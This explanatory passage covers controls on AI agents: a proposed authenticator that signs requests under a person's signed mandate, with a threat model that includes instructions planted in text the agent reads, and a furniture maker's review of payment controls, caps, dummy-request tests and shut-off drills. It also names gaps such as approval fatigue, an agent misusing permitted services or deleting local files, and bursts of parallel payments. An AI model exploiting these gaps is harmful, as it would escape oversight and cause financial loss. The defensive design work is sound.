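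### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026, Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed giving agents something like a passkey. An agent can't use an ordinary passkey by itself because each use requires a gesture from a person.

In Ganesan's design, the agent never holds a key. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs requests for the agent. The software that runs the agent supplies the website's name from the live connection, so planted text can't cause the model to sign in to a false site. A person uses her passkey to sign a mandate that lists the services and actions allowed, the expiry date and any actions that need fresh approval. When the agent attempts an action that needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to her device, and her approval covers that action only. The authenticator also keeps a signed record of each request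 it grants or refuses, linked to earlier records so that deleting one would leave a gap.

The threat model, which sets out the attackers that the design should withstand, includes four:

- someone who plants instructions in text the agent reads
- a malicious program on the same computer, running with the user's privileges
- someone who operates a server the agent contacts, or who records its traffic
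- someone who has altered the software on a cloud machine where the agent runs

Ganesan excludes physical attacks on the secure hardware, a compromised identity provider (the service that verifies the identities of a company's users), attackers with administrator control of a developer's computer, and people who knowingly approve harmful actions.

Ganesan hasn't built the full system and reports no measurements of security, speed or ease of use. The closest thing to a test is Ganesan's judgement that the design would have blocked three of five publicly documented incidents and contained the other two. One of the three involved malicious software packages that collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. That judgement is plausible, since a program can't copy a key that the hardware won't release.

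A worm stole developers' publishing tokens and spread by adding itself to the packages they maintained. Ganesan expects the design to block it, partly because a person would have to approve each release. That assumes developers would refuse a release they hadn't started. They might, since such a request would be rare and surprising. But Ganesan acknowledges that approval fatigue is a risk and that only user studies can show how carefully people read these requests.

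The design also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a service that its mandate allows, or from deleting files on its own computer, which needs no credential. For the furniture maker, the design could protect the agent's identity and its list of permitted actions, but the company would still need its daily total and hold.

### A review of supplier payments

The furniture maker had five controls on payments before it introduced the agent, which now works in the clerk's account. The table applies the review questions to each.

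| Control | Human limit | Verdict | Replacement | Test and failing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in: password and code each morning | The clerk stops when she goes home | Fails | The agent's own identity, ten-minute tokens, no power to change bank details | Attempt forbidden actions with the agent's credential; fails if any succeeds or the log shows only the clerk |
| Daily limit: $10,000 a payment, no daily total | The clerk makes at most ten payments an hour | Holds if reset | A total of $50,000 in any 24 hours | Submit 500 dummy payments of $10,000 at once; fails if more than five go through |
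| Manager approval: every payment | The clerk creates few enough requests to read | Shifts the burden | Automatic matching; the manager approves only new suppliers, changed bank details and mismatches | Give the manager 30 dummy bad requests; fails if she approves three or more |
| Unusual-payment alert: email about odd hours or amounts | The clerk keeps regular hours, and harm builds up slowly | Fails | Automatic pause when the agent reaches the total or tries an unlisted account; a call to someone on duty | Start a burst of dummy payments at 3 a.m.; fails if the agent can pay a minute after the trigger or nobody responds within 30 minutes |
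| One-day hold: 24 hours to cancel | The list is short, and someone is there to read it | Holds if reset | One working day; new and changed accounts at the top of the list; the agent can't shorten the hold | Add a dummy wrong payment on Friday evening; fails if it reaches the point of release |

The $50,000 daily limit has to apply to the company's bank account. If it applied to each agent, ten agents could pay out $500,000. The payment system must also subtract each payment from the allowance before it checks the next one. Otherwise, it could check many payments that arrive together against the full $50,000, which is why the test submits all 500 at once.

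Manager approval changes the most. The manager used to receive about 200 requests a week and now gets about seven: three new suppliers or changes of bank details, two false alarms from the matching, and perhaps two genuine mismatches. At ten minutes each, these take her an hour and ten minutes a week, and she has time to phone the supplier. She should use a number from the company's own records, because the number on a false invoice may belong to the person who sent it.

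The one-day hold is sound because a day is as long for an agent as it is for a person. But a payment entered at six on a Friday evening used to go out on Saturday evening, when nobody was at work to cancel it. Counting the hold in working days fixes this, though some suppliers get their money two days later.

### Testing the replacements

The company should run these tests only on its own systems, with the agreement of whoever is responsible for them. The safest place to run them is a copy of the payment system with no connection to the bank. Tests of people have to use the real queue, so each dummy request needs a hidden mark that makes the system discard it even if everyone approves it. The company should check that the mark works before relying on it. Before testing, it also needs to write down what counts as failure, since it's easy to excuse a disappointing result afterwards.

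Replaying past logs shows how a new rule would have treated real work. The company made 40 payments on each of 250 working days last year, so its log contains 10,000 payments. It runs them through the matching check in the test copy and counts the legitimate payments the check stops and the known mistakes the check lets through. The company might decide that the check fails if it stops more than 100 legitimate payments (1% of all payments) or misses any known mistake.

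If the log contains only 12 known mistakes, a check could catch all of them and still miss many others. A check that catches 78% of such mistakes would have about a 5% chance of catching all 12. The company can add invented mistakes, such as duplicate invoices and altered account numbers, to get a better estimate.

Old logs also record what people did, and an agent may make different mistakes. Before letting the agent pay anyone, the company can have it prepare payments for a few weeks while the clerk keeps making the real ones. The company can then examine any differences between the two lists, some of which may be due to the clerk's errors.

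The company can test whether the manager notices harmful requests by sending her dummy ones. She should know that the company runs such tests but not when, and the results should lead to changes in the process before anyone blames her. The dummy requests need to be rare, because reviewers who expect bad requests look harder. One a week among seven real requests is already a lot, and at that pace it takes 30 weeks to collect 30 results.

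The threshold of three approvals is a compromise. A manager who misses 20% of bad requests would fail the test about 96% of the time, but one who misses 5% would also fail about 19% of the time by bad luck, so a narrow failure is a reason to test again. The company should also count the honest requests she refuses. If she fails clearly, more training is unlikely to be enough, so the company should give her fewer requests or better evidence, or remove more of the agent's abilities.

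Timed shut-off drills measure how long people take to notice a problem and stop the agent. Someone outside the finance team starts a burst of dummy payments in the test copy, with its alerts connected to the real duty phone, and records when the person on duty notices, when she decides to act and when the last payment goes through. The three times show where the delay is. If she notices within two minutes but spends forty looking for someone with permission to stop the agent, she needs that permission herself.

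The drill also shows why the cap has to come first. An agent with no daily cap that makes 500 payments an hour, each of $10,000, pays out $50,000 in 36 seconds. No one on call at three in the morning will reliably stop it that fast. With a daily cap, the automatic pause limits the immediate loss, and the person on duty has until the allowance frees up again to find out what happened.

After each drill, the company should try the agent's old token and credential to confirm that neither works. It should also check that the clerk can still pay suppliers by hand. A day's 40 invoices take her four hours at six minutes each. If she no longer knows how to pay them, or if stopping the agent has locked her out too, the drill has failed, because staff will hesitate to use a shut-off that also stops payments to suppliers.

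A pass applies only to the agent and permissions that the company tested. A new model may read invoices differently or try things the old one never did. The company should therefore repeat the replay and the forbidden-action tests whenever the agent's developer changes the model, and before giving the agent any new ability.
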